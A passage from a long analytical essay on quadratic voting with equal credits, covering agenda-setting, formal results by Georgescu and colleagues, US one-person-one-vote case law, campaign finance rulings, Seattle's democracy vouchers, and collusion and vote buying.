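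This can change the result. Suppose two voters each value one issue at 3 and another at 4. Both support a measure on the first issue, and the voter with ten times as much at stake opposes it. The measure passes by 12 votes to 6, although its supporters gain 6 units of benefit in total and its opponent loses 30. One person, one vote would also have passed it, by two to one. Quadratic voting with money would have defeated it if all three were equally rich.

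Under a fixed budget, voters gain no power by declaring that everything matters enormously to them. People who value equality for its own sake may welcome this. If such declarations did bring power, most voters would make them, and no official could check whether they were true. People who want the vote to do the most good overall have more reason to object.

Equal budgets do not equalise the number of votes either. Under quadratic pricing, 100 credits buy ten votes for a voter with one concern and 20 for a voter with four equal concerns. Yet the voter with 20 votes may benefit less. Suppose each has 12 units at stake, the first all on one issue and the second 3 on each of four issues. If each vote has a chance p of changing the result, the first can expect to gain 10 × 12 × p = 120p from her ballot, and the second 20 × 3 × p = 60p. If each cast one vote per issue, both would gain 12p. At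 a linear price of one credit per vote, both would have 100 votes, and the first would gain four times as much as the second.

One person, one vote therefore treats people with the same total stake alike, while credits favour those whose stakes are concentrated. Defenders can reply that credits are meant to do this, since the voter with one concern gives up her say on three issues that do not matter to her. The reply is less convincing if those with many concerns are mostly people in difficulty, whose rent, benefits, clinic and school are all on the same ballot.

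The formula also depends on voters thinking that every issue is equally close, much as the proof by Lalley and Weyl depends on a shared estimate of p. When a voter thinks some issues are closer than others, her votes are proportional to p times u on each issue. If the voter with values of 3 and 4 believes that one more vote is twice as likely to decide the issue she values at 3, she casts about 8.3 votes on it and 5.5 on the other. Someone reading her ballot would wrongly infer that she cares more about the first issue. Her votes depend on both her priorities and her guesses about other voters, and nobody counting the ballots can separate the two.

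### Who writes the ballot

Whoever decides which questions appear on the ballot can force a group to spend its credits. Suppose 100 voters each have 10 credits to spend on ten issues. A voter who puts one credit on every issue casts one vote on each, just as under one person, one vote. One of the issues is a bill to close the schools that teach in the language of a group of 20 voters. Of the other 80 voters, 60 support the bill and 20 oppose it, and each casts one vote on it.

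Suppose 100 voters each have 10 credits to spend across ten issues, and casting n votes on an issue costs n² credits. A group of 20 wants to keep its schools, and 20 other voters side with it, so with one vote each they lose by 60 to 40. With credits they can win if each member of the group casts more than 2 votes, which costs more than 4 credits. That leaves each member less than 6 credits for the other nine issues. If they spread those evenly, they cast about 0.82 of a vote on each, while everyone else casts one. Keeping their schools therefore reduces their weight on every other issue by almost a fifth. Suppose that they and 31 other voters oppose a new tax that 49 voters support. With one vote each, they would have defeated it by 51 to 49, but now it passes by 49 to about 47.

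The sponsors can write more than one such bill. Defeating two would cost each member of the group over 8 credits, leaving enough for at most half a vote on each of the other eight issues. Defeating three would cost each member over 12 credits, which is more than their budget, so at least one would pass. The 60 supporters never need to spend more than one credit each on any issue. If they expect the group's defence, they can also outvote it for less than 2 credits each, even if the group spends its whole budget on one bill.

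A defender of credits might reply that the group can still put one credit on each issue. It would then lose the bill by 60 to 40, as it would under one person, one vote, and keep its full weight on other issues. If its members instead use the new option that credits give them and spend 4 on the bill, they presumably think its passage would be worse than losing influence elsewhere.

A critic can answer that the other 80 voters do not face this choice. Each member of the group has the same budget as every other voter, but the group spends credits on protection that nobody else needs, and it needs that protection because of the questions the ballot's writers chose. Accounts of equality that look at politics as a whole usually compare what citizens start with. This example suggests that they should also consider who sets the questions.

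The critic's argument is stronger when the group would have been safe under one person, one vote. Suppose only 45 of the other 80 voters support the bill and 35 oppose it, so that with one vote each it fails 55 to 45. If 20 of the supporters dislike the group enough to put all their credits on the bill, they cast about 3.16 votes each and raise its total to about 88. The group then needs about 2.7 votes each to stop it, which takes more than 7 credits per member. The 20 supporters give up their say on everything else, which most people would not do, but members of a committed hostile movement might.

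Agendas can be manipulated under majority rule too, as when a legislature passes an unpopular measure by attaching it to a popular one. Credits add another method, because dividing a question into parts changes how much weight people have on it. Suppose a voter values a transport plan at 8 and a school reform at 6, and so casts 8 votes and 6. If officials divide the plan into four questions worth 2 each to her, she casts about 2.8 votes on each of them and 8.3 on the schools. A voter who cares only about transport goes from ten votes on the plan to five on each part, so his weight on transport rises from 1.25 times hers to 1.8 times. Sponsors therefore have a reason to split a plan if their supporters care about little else, and to keep it whole if their supporters have many other concerns.

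Credits do remove one agenda problem that comes with money, which is that some people can profit from divisive questions. The political scientists John Patty and Maggie Penn point out that when quadratic voting uses money, people who do not care about a question still share in the revenue from it. Those people would want bitterly divisive questions on the ballot, because such questions bring in the most money.

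A country could reduce the remaining problems by keeping certain questions off the ballot, as constitutions do when they protect religious freedom, or by having an independent commission do the drafting. It could also guarantee every voter a minimum say on every issue. Under Casella and Gelman's scheme, the group of 20 could add their bonus votes to the schools bill, tie it at 60 to 60, and still have a regular vote on each of the other nine issues.

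### Formal results on fixed budgets

Most of the mathematical work on quadratic voting assumes that voters pay in money. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formally models voting with credits. It covers a single election with several possible outcomes, such as candidates for mayor, rather than a series of separate referendums. Every voter has the same budget and may cast whole votes for or against each candidate, where n votes on a candidate use n² credits. The candidate with the highest total wins, and a random draw settles ties.

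Georgescu and colleagues prove that a candidate whom at least half the voters rank first can lose, which they describe as safety from the tyranny of the majority. Their proof is an example with three voters and two candidates. Two voters cast one vote each for one candidate, and the third casts three votes for the other, who wins by 3 to 2. The third voter has spent 9 credits and the others 1 each. The example fits money better than credits, because unspent credits are worthless in this model and the two have no reason to hold back. If they also spent 9 credits each, they would win by 6 to 3. With equal budgets and only two candidates, a majority that spends all its credits always wins. With three or more candidates, it can lose if its members spread their credits among several of them.

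The same theorem covers what happens when a new candidate enters the race. Under ordinary voting, two similar candidates can split their supporters and let a less popular rival win. Georgescu and colleagues prove that quadratic voting avoids this, with or without a fixed budget. They also prove that a new candidate cannot reverse the order of two existing ones. Both proofs assume that voters keep their votes on the existing candidates the same when the new one appears.

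A voter who has spent her whole budget cannot meet that assumption if she also wants to support the newcomer. Suppose 55 voters put all 100 credits on one candidate and 45 put all theirs on her rival, so that she wins by 550 votes to 450. If a near-copy of her joins the race and her supporters divide their credits equally between the two, each gets about 389 votes and the rival wins. The theorem thus leaves out the fact that every additional item competes for the same credits, which gives power to whoever writes the ballot.

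Georgescu and colleagues also prove that under quadratic voting, a voter can sometimes do better by giving another candidate more votes than she gives her favourite. If her favourite has no chance, she does best to spend her credits on helping an acceptable candidate beat one she dislikes. Score voting, in which people rate every candidate on a fixed scale, avoids this fault because giving the favourite a top score doesn't limit the scores a voter can give the others. One person, one vote shares the fault, since supporters of a minor party may abandon it to keep a disliked candidate out.

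They suggest that the efficiency results for money also hold for fixed budgets in a large society. They reason that people who pay in money spend less as the electorate grows, so even a small budget would be enough for everyone. The formula for dividing credits gives reason to doubt this. Even small payments in money reflect how much people care, but with credits, a voter with ten times as much at stake as another casts the same ballot if they have the same relative priorities.

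Equal budgets give equal power only if people vote separately. Suppose Ann casts nine votes on housing and one on parks, while Bob, who agrees with her on both, casts one on housing and nine on parks. Each spends 82 credits. If they agree to cast five votes each on both, the totals stay at ten and ten, but each spends only 50 credits and has 32 left to buy more votes. Georgescu and colleagues prove that voters can find such bargains whenever their priorities differ in certain ways, a condition the researchers expect almost any real election to meet. No participant in these bargains spends more credits than before. The best protection the researchers offer is a ballot so secret that Bob could not prove to Ann that he had kept his promise.

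Georgescu and colleagues also found a method for testing whether a proposed set of ballots is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no voter could do better by changing only his or her own ballot. Checking every possible ballot would take impossibly long when there are many candidates, but the running time of their method grows only moderately with the number of candidates and the size of the budget. The method does not show that an equilibrium exists, or that voters who reached one would choose well. Casella and Sanchez's question of how strategic voters would behave with credits across several separate elections therefore remains open.

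### One person, one vote in American law

In the United States, one person, one vote is also a rule of constitutional law. The phrase entered the law through the Supreme Court's decision in *Gray v. Sanders* (1963), a case about Georgia's Democratic primary, which in practice decided who would hold office. Georgia counted the primary by county units. Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, had 14 per cent of the state's population but 1.5 per cent of the units. Tiny Echols County had one unit for every 938 residents and Fulton had one for every 92,721, so one resident of Echols counted for as much as 99 residents of Fulton. Georgia narrowed the gap to 14 to 1 while the case was under way, but the Court still struck down the system.

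Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the Court that everyone who takes part in an election within a given area must have "an equal vote", whatever their race, sex, occupation, income or place of residence. He based this on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection of the laws. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that neither England nor America had ever universally accepted the principle, and that the Electoral College, which chooses the president, violates it. Douglas had answered that the Electoral College was a historical compromise, written into the Constitution, that states could not copy.

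The Court extended the principle to legislative districts the next year. Alabama had not redrawn its districts since 1900, although its population had moved to the cities. In *Reynolds v. Sims*, excerpted by the National Constitution Center, Chief Justice Earl Warren compared unequal districts to a law that let some people vote "two, five, or 10 times" for their representatives while others voted once. He concluded that diluting a person's vote can violate the right to vote as surely as denying it. States must therefore give all citizens substantially equal representation in their legislatures, wherever they live.

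Each side of the argument about credits can find support in these opinions. Under credit quadratic voting, one person could cast ten votes on a referendum while another cast one. Douglas also wrote that every vote "is entitled to be counted once", which fits credits badly. But Georgia and Alabama gave people's votes different weights because of where they lived, and voters could change that only by moving. Credits give everyone the same options, and the differences in how many votes people cast come from their own choices. Warren described equal protection as "uniform treatment of persons standing in the same relation" to what the government does, and an equal budget seems to meet that description. Money quadratic voting would be harder to defend, since Douglas listed income among the things that must not affect a person's vote.

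The blog post *Quadratic voting and types of one person, one vote* (Technically Exists, 2020) shows that much depends on the details of the scheme. It distinguishes three formal meanings of "one person, one vote." The weakest requires that every voter can choose from the same set of ballots. A stronger one requires that the result stay the same if voters swap ballots. The strongest also requires that every ballot have an opposite that exactly cancels it.

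Money quadratic voting fails even the weakest test, because richer people can cast ballots that others cannot afford. Credits that voters can save from one election to the next also fail it, because people start each election with different balances. If everyone gets a fresh budget for each election and cannot save it, the scheme passes the weakest test. It also passes the swapping test if officials add up the votes across the whole electorate. It passes the strongest test only if the ballot also lets people vote against candidates. In a three-candidate race, a voter with 100 credits can give one candidate ten votes. Cancelling those votes would take 200 credits if it meant giving ten votes to each of the other two candidates, but only 100 if people could cast ten votes against the first.

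Cumulative voting, which gives each voter one vote per seat and lets them put several on one candidate, is the closest system to credits that American courts have considered. On a five-member council, a group with just over a sixth of the voters can guarantee itself a seat by giving one candidate all its votes. Mulroy, in *Authority of Courts to Adopt Alternative Electoral Schemes*, reports that no federal law forbids the system and that a number of courts have upheld it. Federal courts may approve it as a remedy under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which bars arrangements that give minorities less opportunity than others to elect candidates of their choice.

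According to *Cumulative and Limited Voting* (2010), the village of Port Chester, New York, proposed cumulative voting as a remedy after a federal court ruled in 2008 against the way it held elections. Federal officials have occasionally resisted cumulative voting. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act used to require some places to get federal approval before changing their election rules. FairVote's *When the U.S. Government Endorses Full Representation* describes a 1994 objection to a cumulative voting plan in Morton, Texas, the only such objection before the article was written. Morton's voting-age population was 44 per cent Hispanic and 7 per cent black, but no member of either minority had ever sat on its council. Voting split along ethnic lines, and minority residents registered and voted less.

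Some places have tried cumulative voting and given it up. In Boerne, also in Texas, the Latino civil rights group whose lawsuit had led to the system became dissatisfied with it. Ballot Access News reported that the group persuaded the council to switch to single-member districts and that a federal judge approved. Opponents of the districts then threatened to sue. These reversals are about how well the system works for minorities and do not make it unconstitutional.

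In *Quadratic Election Law* (2016), Posner and Stephanopoulos accept that quadratic voting with money fits awkwardly with American law, and propose a version that uses artificial currency instead. Every citizen would receive the same amount, perhaps on turning 18, with regular top-ups afterwards, and could use it to buy votes at the quadratic price in local, state and national elections. They think this would raise few, if any, constitutional problems, because it would not make voting harder for the poor and because courts have accepted cumulative voting, which departs further from equal votes.

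They are right about concentration. A cumulative voter with five votes can give one candidate five times as many as someone who spreads them over five candidates gives each. With 25 credits at the quadratic price, a voter can also cast five votes for one candidate, but someone who spreads the credits evenly over the five casts about 2.2 votes for each, so the ratio is only about 2.2 to 1.

The comparison is also weaker because cumulative voters divide their votes within a single election, so everyone who takes part has the same total weight in choosing the council. Under the proposal by Posner and Stephanopoulos, someone who has saved up for years could have several times as much weight in a governor's race as a neighbour who spent her currency on the school board. The two would have received equal amounts over a lifetime, but Douglas wrote about equality among the people who take part in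 a particular election. The precedents give the most support to using credits among candidates for several seats on one body, less to a budget for a set of referendums held on the same day, and the least to a balance that carries over from year to year.

Posner and Stephanopoulos expect even less difficulty with primaries because parties run them, not the government. *Gray v. Sanders*, which was about a party primary, makes that doubtful. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Georgia regulated the primary so closely that the state was responsible for how the party counted the votes. A party that used credits in a state-regulated primary would probably have to defend them under the same rule that applies to the state.

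## How credits differ from campaign money and campaign vouchers

The Supreme Court would not let Georgia give one resident as much voting weight as 99 others, but it does let one American spend a million times as much as another on telling people how to vote. The two positions are consistent because a vote counts towards the result whatever other people think of it, while an advertisement affects the result only if it changes what other people do.

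### What each currency buys

Suppose a developer wants a town to build a marina and has $10,000 to spend. If he prints leaflets, residents can read them and disagree, and each resident still has one vote. If he donates to a councillor's campaign, he may get a meeting that other residents would not, but she still has to win her election and has only one vote on the council. Under money quadratic voting, his $10,000 buys 100 votes for the marina, and he doesn't have to persuade anyone. Under credit quadratic voting, he has the same 100 credits as everyone else, so he can cast at most ten votes, and his $10,000 cannot buy more.

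Leaflets can sometimes win the developer more votes than paying for them directly. If the leaflets win over one resident for every $10, he gains 1,000 votes, ten times as many as he could buy. But those votes come from residents who considered his case and accepted it, and his opponents had the chance to talk them out of it.

In Dworkin's terms, leaflets buy influence, while purchased votes buy impact, the effect of a person's own vote alone.

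| Currency | Who issues it | Equal for everyone? | Can it buy private goods? | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign donations | Nobody specially; donors use their own money | No | Yes | Influence |
| Campaign vouchers | The government | Yes | No | Influence |
| Money quadratic voting | Nobody specially; voters use their own money | No | Yes | Impact |
| Credit quadratic voting | The government | Yes | No | Impact |

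Credits differ from campaign donations on every point compared here, so a complaint about rich donors does not automatically apply to credits. Credits are much more like campaign vouchers, since the government distributes both equally and people cannot spend either on private goods. The only difference is that vouchers pay for campaigns, while credits decide the vote.

### Spending on persuasion in American law

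In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld federal limits on how much a person may give to a candidate, because a large gift can work as a bribe. It struck down the limits on what people may spend themselves, reasoning that reaching voters costs money, so a cap on spending restricts speech. Defenders of the limits had also argued that they would make citizens more equal in their ability to affect elections. The Court answered that the First Amendment does not allow the government to restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it held that corporations may also spend without limit on their own political messages.

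The Court went further on June 30, 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, striking down limits on how much political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. Two Republican campaign committees and two Republican politicians, including J.D. Vance, had sued in 2022 and lost in the federal appeals court because the Supreme Court had upheld the same limits in 2001. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the 2001 decision relied partly on the danger of donors gaining "undue influence" over an officeholder's judgement. The Court has since rejected that reason. It now accepts only one purpose for restricting campaign money, preventing corruption or its appearance, and it counts only quid pro quo corruption, meaning contributions in exchange for official action.

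The 2001 decision had also relied on the risk that a donor would get around the limit on gifts to a candidate by giving a large sum to the party, which could then spend it on that candidate. The Court answered that the law already treats money earmarked for a candidate as a gift to that candidate, and that disclosure rules let the public see who gave what. Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) reports that the vote was 6 to 3 and the dissent warned of "untold harm" to the political system. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that federal law still caps what an individual may give to a candidate or a party committee.

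Under American law, therefore, income may not affect the weight of a person's vote, but equality is not a valid reason to limit campaign spending. A law that capped everyone's campaign spending at the same sum would be unconstitutional.

In 2017, Posner and Weyl cited the Court's protection of political spending in support of quadratic voting. If citizens may spend freely on politics, even when this somewhat reduces equality, a voting rule might reasonably let them show how strongly they feel. But the Court was protecting a right to speak to other citizens, who can reject what they hear. That right does not include a right to outvote them with purchased votes, which they cannot reject.

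The decisions bar the government from reducing what rich people spend, but it can still pursue equality by giving everyone else something to spend.

### Seattle's vouchers

Seattle uses campaign vouchers, publicly funded coupons that a citizen can give to a candidate's campaign. Voters created the programme in 2015, and KNKX (2025), a local radio station, calls it the first of its kind in the country. Supporters presented it as a response to *Citizens United*. According to Ballotpedia's *Seattle, Washington, Proposition 1, Democracy Voucher Program Property Tax Renewal Measure*, every eligible resident receives four $25 vouchers per election and may give them all to one candidate or divide them among several. Candidates for city office can redeem vouchers only if they agree to limit their spending and the contributions they accept.

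Those conditions do not violate *Buckley*, because candidates choose whether to take part. The Nation's *How $25 Vouchers Can Help Save Our Democracy* counts it as an extra benefit that candidates who want vouchers can be required to refuse money from companies and very large donors. But the conditions do not bind anyone else. An outside group that spent $1 million on its own advertisements would match the full vouchers of 10,000 residents.

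Cities can also help small donors by matching their contributions. In 2015 New York City matched small contributions six to one, so a $10 donation was worth $70 to the candidate. In *A real voice for every voter*, the law professors Ackerman and Ayres (2015) argued that this had produced more small donations but that the share coming from average citizens remained insubstantial. They thought most people would give away vouchers but needed their real money for rent, food and their children's clothes. As with money quadratic voting, giving $10 reduces a poor person's well-being more than a rich person's, even if the city multiplies the donation. Someone who gives away a voucher, whether rich or poor, loses only the chance to give it to another candidate.

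Giving residents equal vouchers does not ensure that they use them equally. The tax that funds Seattle's programme raises about $4.5 million a year, or $9 million for each two-year election cycle. Even with no administrative costs, that would cover the full $100 in vouchers for only 90,000 residents, fewer than half of the 193,080 people who voted in August 2025 on whether to renew the programme. The programme can stay within its budget only if most residents leave some of their vouchers unused. If homeowners use theirs more often than tenants do, homeowners will still have more influence over who can afford to campaign.

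Supporters of Seattle's voucher programme say it has changed who gives. Sundberg (2025), in *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing*, writes that it has won credit for broadening civic involvement. In a statement published by the City of Seattle (2025), the director of a local civic group says that it lets residents become donors "regardless of income, wealth, or citizenship status". The claim is plausible, because vouchers remove the main cost that stops poorer people from donating. But praise from supporters during a renewal campaign is weak evidence that the donors have changed. A better test would compare Seattle's donors with those in earlier elections, or in similar cities without vouchers.

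Jeffers worries that people who cannot vote, such as foreigners, would have no credits and so no part in the exchange. A city can give vouchers to some of these people, because it can let residents help pay for a campaign without letting them vote in the election.

Vouchers are also less secret than votes. Seattle checks every voucher before paying the candidate, and it publishes the giver's name and choice. This makes fraud by campaigns easier to detect, but it also removes the protection that Maloberti sees in the secret ballot. Someone who offered a resident $15 in cash to give a $25 voucher to a particular candidate could look up whether the resident had done so, whereas someone who bribed a voter to spend credits on an issue could not check if the ballot was secret.

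Seattle's voters renewed the programme for ten years by 59 per cent to 41. The new tax adds $1.50 for every $100,000 of a property's assessed value, so the owner of an $800,000 house pays $12 a year. The city plans to consult on further improvements, according to Grimes (2025) of the Sightline Institute, a research group.

### Hasen's quadratic vouchers

Hasen accepts letting people show how strongly they feel, but he objects to credits because they make people trade votes on one question for votes on another. In the abstract on his Election Law Blog, he proposes applying the quadratic idea to campaign vouchers instead. He argues that this would be practical and bring many of the benefits Posner and Weyl expect from credits, without some of the drawbacks.

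He had earlier proposed giving every voter vouchers for federal elections, to pass on to candidates or interest groups, according to an article abstract quoted in Democracy Chronicles' *Homeless political donors*. With limited exceptions, nobody could have spent any other money to support or oppose a candidate. He wanted each person to have "roughly equal political capital" whatever their wealth, education or organisational ability. Excluding private money would conflict with *Buckley*, so vouchers in the United States can compete with private donations but cannot replace them.

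One way to apply quadratic pricing to vouchers is to give each resident 100 voucher credits and have the government pay a candidate $10 times the square root of the credits that each supporter gives. A resident who gives all 100 credits to one candidate provides $100. If she gives 25 each to four candidates, she provides $50 to each, or $200 in total. Seattle's vouchers are worth $100 in total however she divides them. The quadratic version therefore rewards people for spreading their support, just as quadratic voting with credits rewards people for voting on several issues.

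Posner and Stephanopoulos suggest a similar rule for private donations. Taxes and subsidies would make the amount a candidate receives from each contribution proportional to the contribution's square root. A $10,000 gift would then be worth ten times as much to the candidate as a $100 gift, instead of a hundred times as much. The tax on large gifts would probably face a serious constitutional challenge.

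Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) propose a different formula for public funding and mention campaign finance as one use for it. The formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the total. One person who gives $100 secures $100 for a candidate, while a hundred people who give $1 each secure $10,000. This strongly favours candidates with many supporters. If two candidates share a fixed public fund, and one has 200 supporters and the other 100, all giving the same amount, the fund is divided in the ratio of 200² to 100² and the more popular candidate gets 80 per cent. Without the final squaring, she would get two-thirds. A group that hoped vouchers would protect it from a larger one should prefer the rule without squaring.

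Either version avoids many of Hasen and Jeffers's objections to credits. A voter can give all her vouchers to a candidate who wants to abolish cash bail and still cast a full vote on the school board. If she divides her vouchers badly, she wastes some campaign funding but loses no voting weight. Voters with no stake in a question also keep a full vote on it, although they may hear more from the side whose supporters gave more.

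For the same reason, vouchers do less for a persistent minority. In the example of 40 voters who lose to the same 60 on ten issues, the 40 can use credits to win some of the ten even if nobody changes sides. Vouchers can fund a better campaign, but the 40 still lose every vote unless they persuade at least 11 of the 60. Seattle's vouchers also go to candidates, whose platforms cover many issues, so they only indirectly show how strongly a resident feels about any one issue.

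### Open purchase and hidden influence

Laurence and Sher criticise quadratic voting with money for letting wealth affect votes. Posner and Weyl reply that wealth already affects politics through lobbying, donations and personal contacts, and that the fair comparison is with this system, not an ideal one. They argue that selling votes openly would reduce other ways of buying influence.

Posner and Weyl argue that money quadratic voting would change whom campaigns try to persuade. Under one person, one vote, campaigns target people who hardly care, because a little advertising can change their minds and their votes count as much as anyone else's. Under money quadratic voting, such people would buy hardly any votes, so campaigns would concentrate on people who care a great deal. Posner and Weyl suggest that these people may be more open to reasoned argument because their own money is at stake.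 The money that the rich spent on votes would also go back to other citizens instead of to television stations.

Posner and Weyl add that donors already get a say over public projects by paying for them. Wealthy people helped finance New York's Central Park and Chicago's Millennium Park in return for influence over the designs, and Posner and Weyl think quadratic voting would make such bargains more transparent and fair. They are also unsure whether limits on donations do much good, because the limits restrict people who care intensely as well as people who are rich.

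The claim about advertising is reasonable, but it does not show that rich people would stop spending on influence. Under quadratic pricing, each further vote costs more than the last. Someone who has already bought 500 votes would pay $1,001 for the next one, so he would do better to buy an advertisement if it could win over a one-vote supporter for less. The rising price that stops a rich person from dominating the ballot therefore also gives him a reason to keep paying for campaigns.

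Lobbying could also become more valuable. In the version Posner and Weyl sketch for legislatures, representatives would buy votes on bills with money that would otherwise go back to their districts. A lobbyist who won over a representative might then gain several votes on a bill instead of one. The representative's constituents would bear the cost and, if they noticed, could vote against her at the next election.

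Laurence and Sher do not concede that quadratic voting would reduce the influence of wealth overall, and they ask for a more detailed proposal and for evidence. Even if it did, they argue, the reduction might not be enough. A voting rule that itself favours the rich, they say, is a stronger sign that society does not care about giving everyone an equal say than the other ways rich people can gain influence. They doubt that any reduction in informal inequality would be large enough to make up for this.

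The signal seems too weak to support this argument alone. Suppose that in one country votes are equal but rich people's advertising usually decides the result, while in another votes are for sale but the poor get their way more often. A poor person might well choose to live in the second country, whatever its voting rule implied about her standing.

A better reason for treating the voting rule differently is that citizens use it to change other rules. If votes are equal, people who think money has too much influence can vote to limit it. If votes are for sale, rich people have more weight in that vote too. Under Seattle's renewed voucher tax, the owner of an $800,000 house pays $12 a year and the owner of a $500 million office tower pays $7,500, but each had at most one vote on the tax. Under money quadratic voting, if both cared only about their tax bills, the tower's owner would have bought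 625 times as many votes against the vouchers as the owner of the house. This argument is limited in the United States, where no ordinary vote can overturn *Buckley*.

Posner and Weyl offer another comparison, which partly supports the other side. American agencies often decide whether a regulation is worthwhile by adding up what people would pay for its benefits, so the preferences of the rich already count for more. But as Posner and Weyl acknowledge in a footnote, agencies value every life equally, although the method in principle implies a higher value for the lives of the rich. Governments seem less willing to accept inequality when they have to write it into a rule.

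### Equal credits and private influence

Equal credits avoid Laurence and Sher's complaint about the voting rule, because wealth does not affect the size of anyone's budget. They also lose the benefit that Posner and Weyl claim for open vote buying, which is that a rich person who can buy votes might spend less on lobbyists and donations. A rich person who cannot buy credits does not have that alternative, so credits remove wealth from the ballot without giving the wealthy any reason to spend less on campaigns. Posner and Weyl's case against hidden influence therefore cannot simply be applied to credits.

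Credits fare less well on the point about signals. Suppose a city publishes credit ballot results showing that residents of a wealthy district cast twice as many votes per person on a zoning measure as residents of a poor district. The poorer residents may have spent their credits on rent control, and everyone had the same budget. But people who look only at the zoning result could conclude that the rich count for more. A city that adopted credits would need to explain why that is wrong, and the explanation would be harder to accept if the wealthy district had also paid for most of the advertising.

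A city could adopt both vouchers and credits, since neither can replace the other. A tenant could use vouchers to help pay for a leaflet and credits to give her vote more weight on rent control. Neither system limits what a landlord may spend on his own advertisements.

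## Whether wealth and organisation still buy influence

An equal budget does not stop a rich landlord from paying other people to spend their credits his way. Organised voters also gain by evening out their votes, as Ann and Bob did on housing and parks, and the gain can be much larger in a big group.

### Pooling credits

*Quadratic voting and collusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that collusion is a major weakness of quadratic voting, using an example like the following. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each, and one cares only about a new bus line and the other only about a library. If each spends everything on her own issue, each project gets ten votes. If both put 50 credits on each issue, each voter casts about 7.1 votes for each project, so each project gets about 14.

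The gain grows with the size of the group. If 25 voters each care about a different issue and all spread their credits evenly over the 25, each casts two votes per issue, and every issue gets 50 votes instead of ten. A group of n such voters multiplies its votes by √n. The multiplier stops growing when the group has as many members as the ballot has issues. A thousand people who divide equally into supporters of ten different causes can raise their votes on each from 1,000 to about 3,160, and recruiting more members won't improve that ratio.

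Voters gain nothing by pooling at a linear price. If 25 voters each put four credits on every issue, each issue gets 100 votes, the same as if one voter had put 100 credits on it. Pooling can gain them even more under one person, one vote than under the quadratic price, because a voter who cares about one issue out of 25 has 24 votes that she doesn't mind giving away.

| Rule | Votes per issue if 25 voters act alone | Votes per issue if they pool | Multiplier |
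|---|---|---|---|
| Linear points, 100 credits | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Credit quadratic voting, 100 credits | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| One person, one vote | 1 | 25 | 25 |

*Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, first argued that quadratic voting gives blocs an advantage that ordinary voting does not. The blogger then added a correction accepting that groups gain from trading votes under both systems. A reader argued that steeper prices give people more reason to collude, with one person, one vote as the extreme case. The table supports this argument, although it exaggerates the gain from pooling under one person, one vote. Many people have mild opinions on issues that hardly affect them, and they would have to vote against some of those opinions to keep their side of the bargain.

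Some readers of the LessWrong post asked how pooling differs from ordinary coalition-building, such as the Teamsters union's support for the civil rights movement. The difference is why people spend their credits. If a union member comes to care about civil rights and spends credits on it, her spending reflects her priorities. If she spends them only because someone else will support her wage bill in return, the totals overstate how much people care about both.

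Georgescu and colleagues show that a group with members on both sides of an issue can save credits by cancelling opposing votes, without changing the result. If one voter plans to cast seven votes for a measure and another plans nine against it, the first can cast none and the second two. The margin is still two votes against, but the first voter has saved 49 credits and the second 77. Both can spend the savings on other issues, at the expense of everyone outside the deal. Members of parliament who "pair" with an opponent, so that both miss a vote, gain no extra votes to use elsewhere.

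### Paying for votes

Voters cannot sell their credits for money, but they might sell the votes those credits produce. If the voter who cares about the library moves one credit to the bus line, she casts one vote there and keeps 9.95 of her 10 votes for the library. She would lose little by accepting $20 from a developer who wanted that vote. Five votes would take 25 of her credits and leave her with about 8.7 votes for the library, so the developer does best to buy a little from each of many people. A thousand votes take 1,000 credits if he buys one from each of a thousand people, and 10,000 if he buys ten from each of a hundred.

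A vote from someone with no opinion is just as cheap to buy under one person, one vote, since casting it doesn't reduce her influence on other issues. Credits make bribery more useful in other ways. If Jeffers is right that people with no stake will save their credits, more people will have an unused first vote to sell, and fewer will vote against the developer on the merits. The developer can also pay people who already agree with him to spend more credits, whereas under one person, one vote he has nothing more to buy from a supporter who is going to vote anyway.

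The secret ballot protects voters in both systems, but quadratic voting requires officials to keep more information secret. According to Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, officials must conceal how many votes each person casts as well as which side they are on, and must not publish even an anonymous list of the amounts spent. In their example, which uses money, someone tells two voters who already favour his candidate to spend exactly $42.13 each, then looks for that amount on the list. Even if he repays them both, he spends $84.26 on votes that would have cost him $168.52 to cast alone.

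Publishing an anonymous list of whole ballots would make bought votes easier to check with credits than with yes-or-no voting. A buyer could tell each seller to divide the credits in a different pattern, then check that the pattern appeared on the list. There are more than four trillion ways to divide 100 whole credits among ten issues, but only 59,049 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, counting abstentions. Officials can prevent these checks by publishing only totals.

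Park and Rivest illustrate how a polling station could use wax to count votes without revealing how many each voter cast. Voters buy blocks whose weight matches the number of votes they want and drop them into a container for their candidate. Officials melt the wax before weighing it, so they can't tell how large each block was. Credits avoid the need to collect and refund money, but if voters can save them for later elections, somebody must record each voter's balance. Anyone who saw that balance before and after an election would know how much the voter had spent.

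Secrecy also gives people who pool their credits a reason to cheat. If the library's supporter breaks the bargain and puts all 100 credits on the library, it gets about 17 votes, more than if she had kept her promise. The bus line gets only seven, fewer than if her partner had voted alone. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so two selfish strangers would not pool.

The LessWrong post replies that people often keep promises nobody can check, but suggests that most people trust too few others for such promises to ruin the system. That seems right for couples and friends, whose extra votes hardly matter in a national referendum, but less so for a church or a union with 50,000 members. Secrecy also doesn't help when a voter can fill in her ballot in front of the buyer, as she can with a postal vote under any voting rule.

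Park and Rivest leave pooling unsolved, and they warn that it would matter in any high-stakes election.

### How large a conspiracy must be

Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, estimated how many conspirators could undermine a vote on a single yes-or-no question in a state the size of California, if people bought votes with money. He assumed that the conspirators were the people with the most extreme views on one side. In a lopsided contest, most voters buy very few votes because a tie is unlikely, so a few extremists acting together can outbid everyone else. If nobody suspects them, three to seven could be enough.

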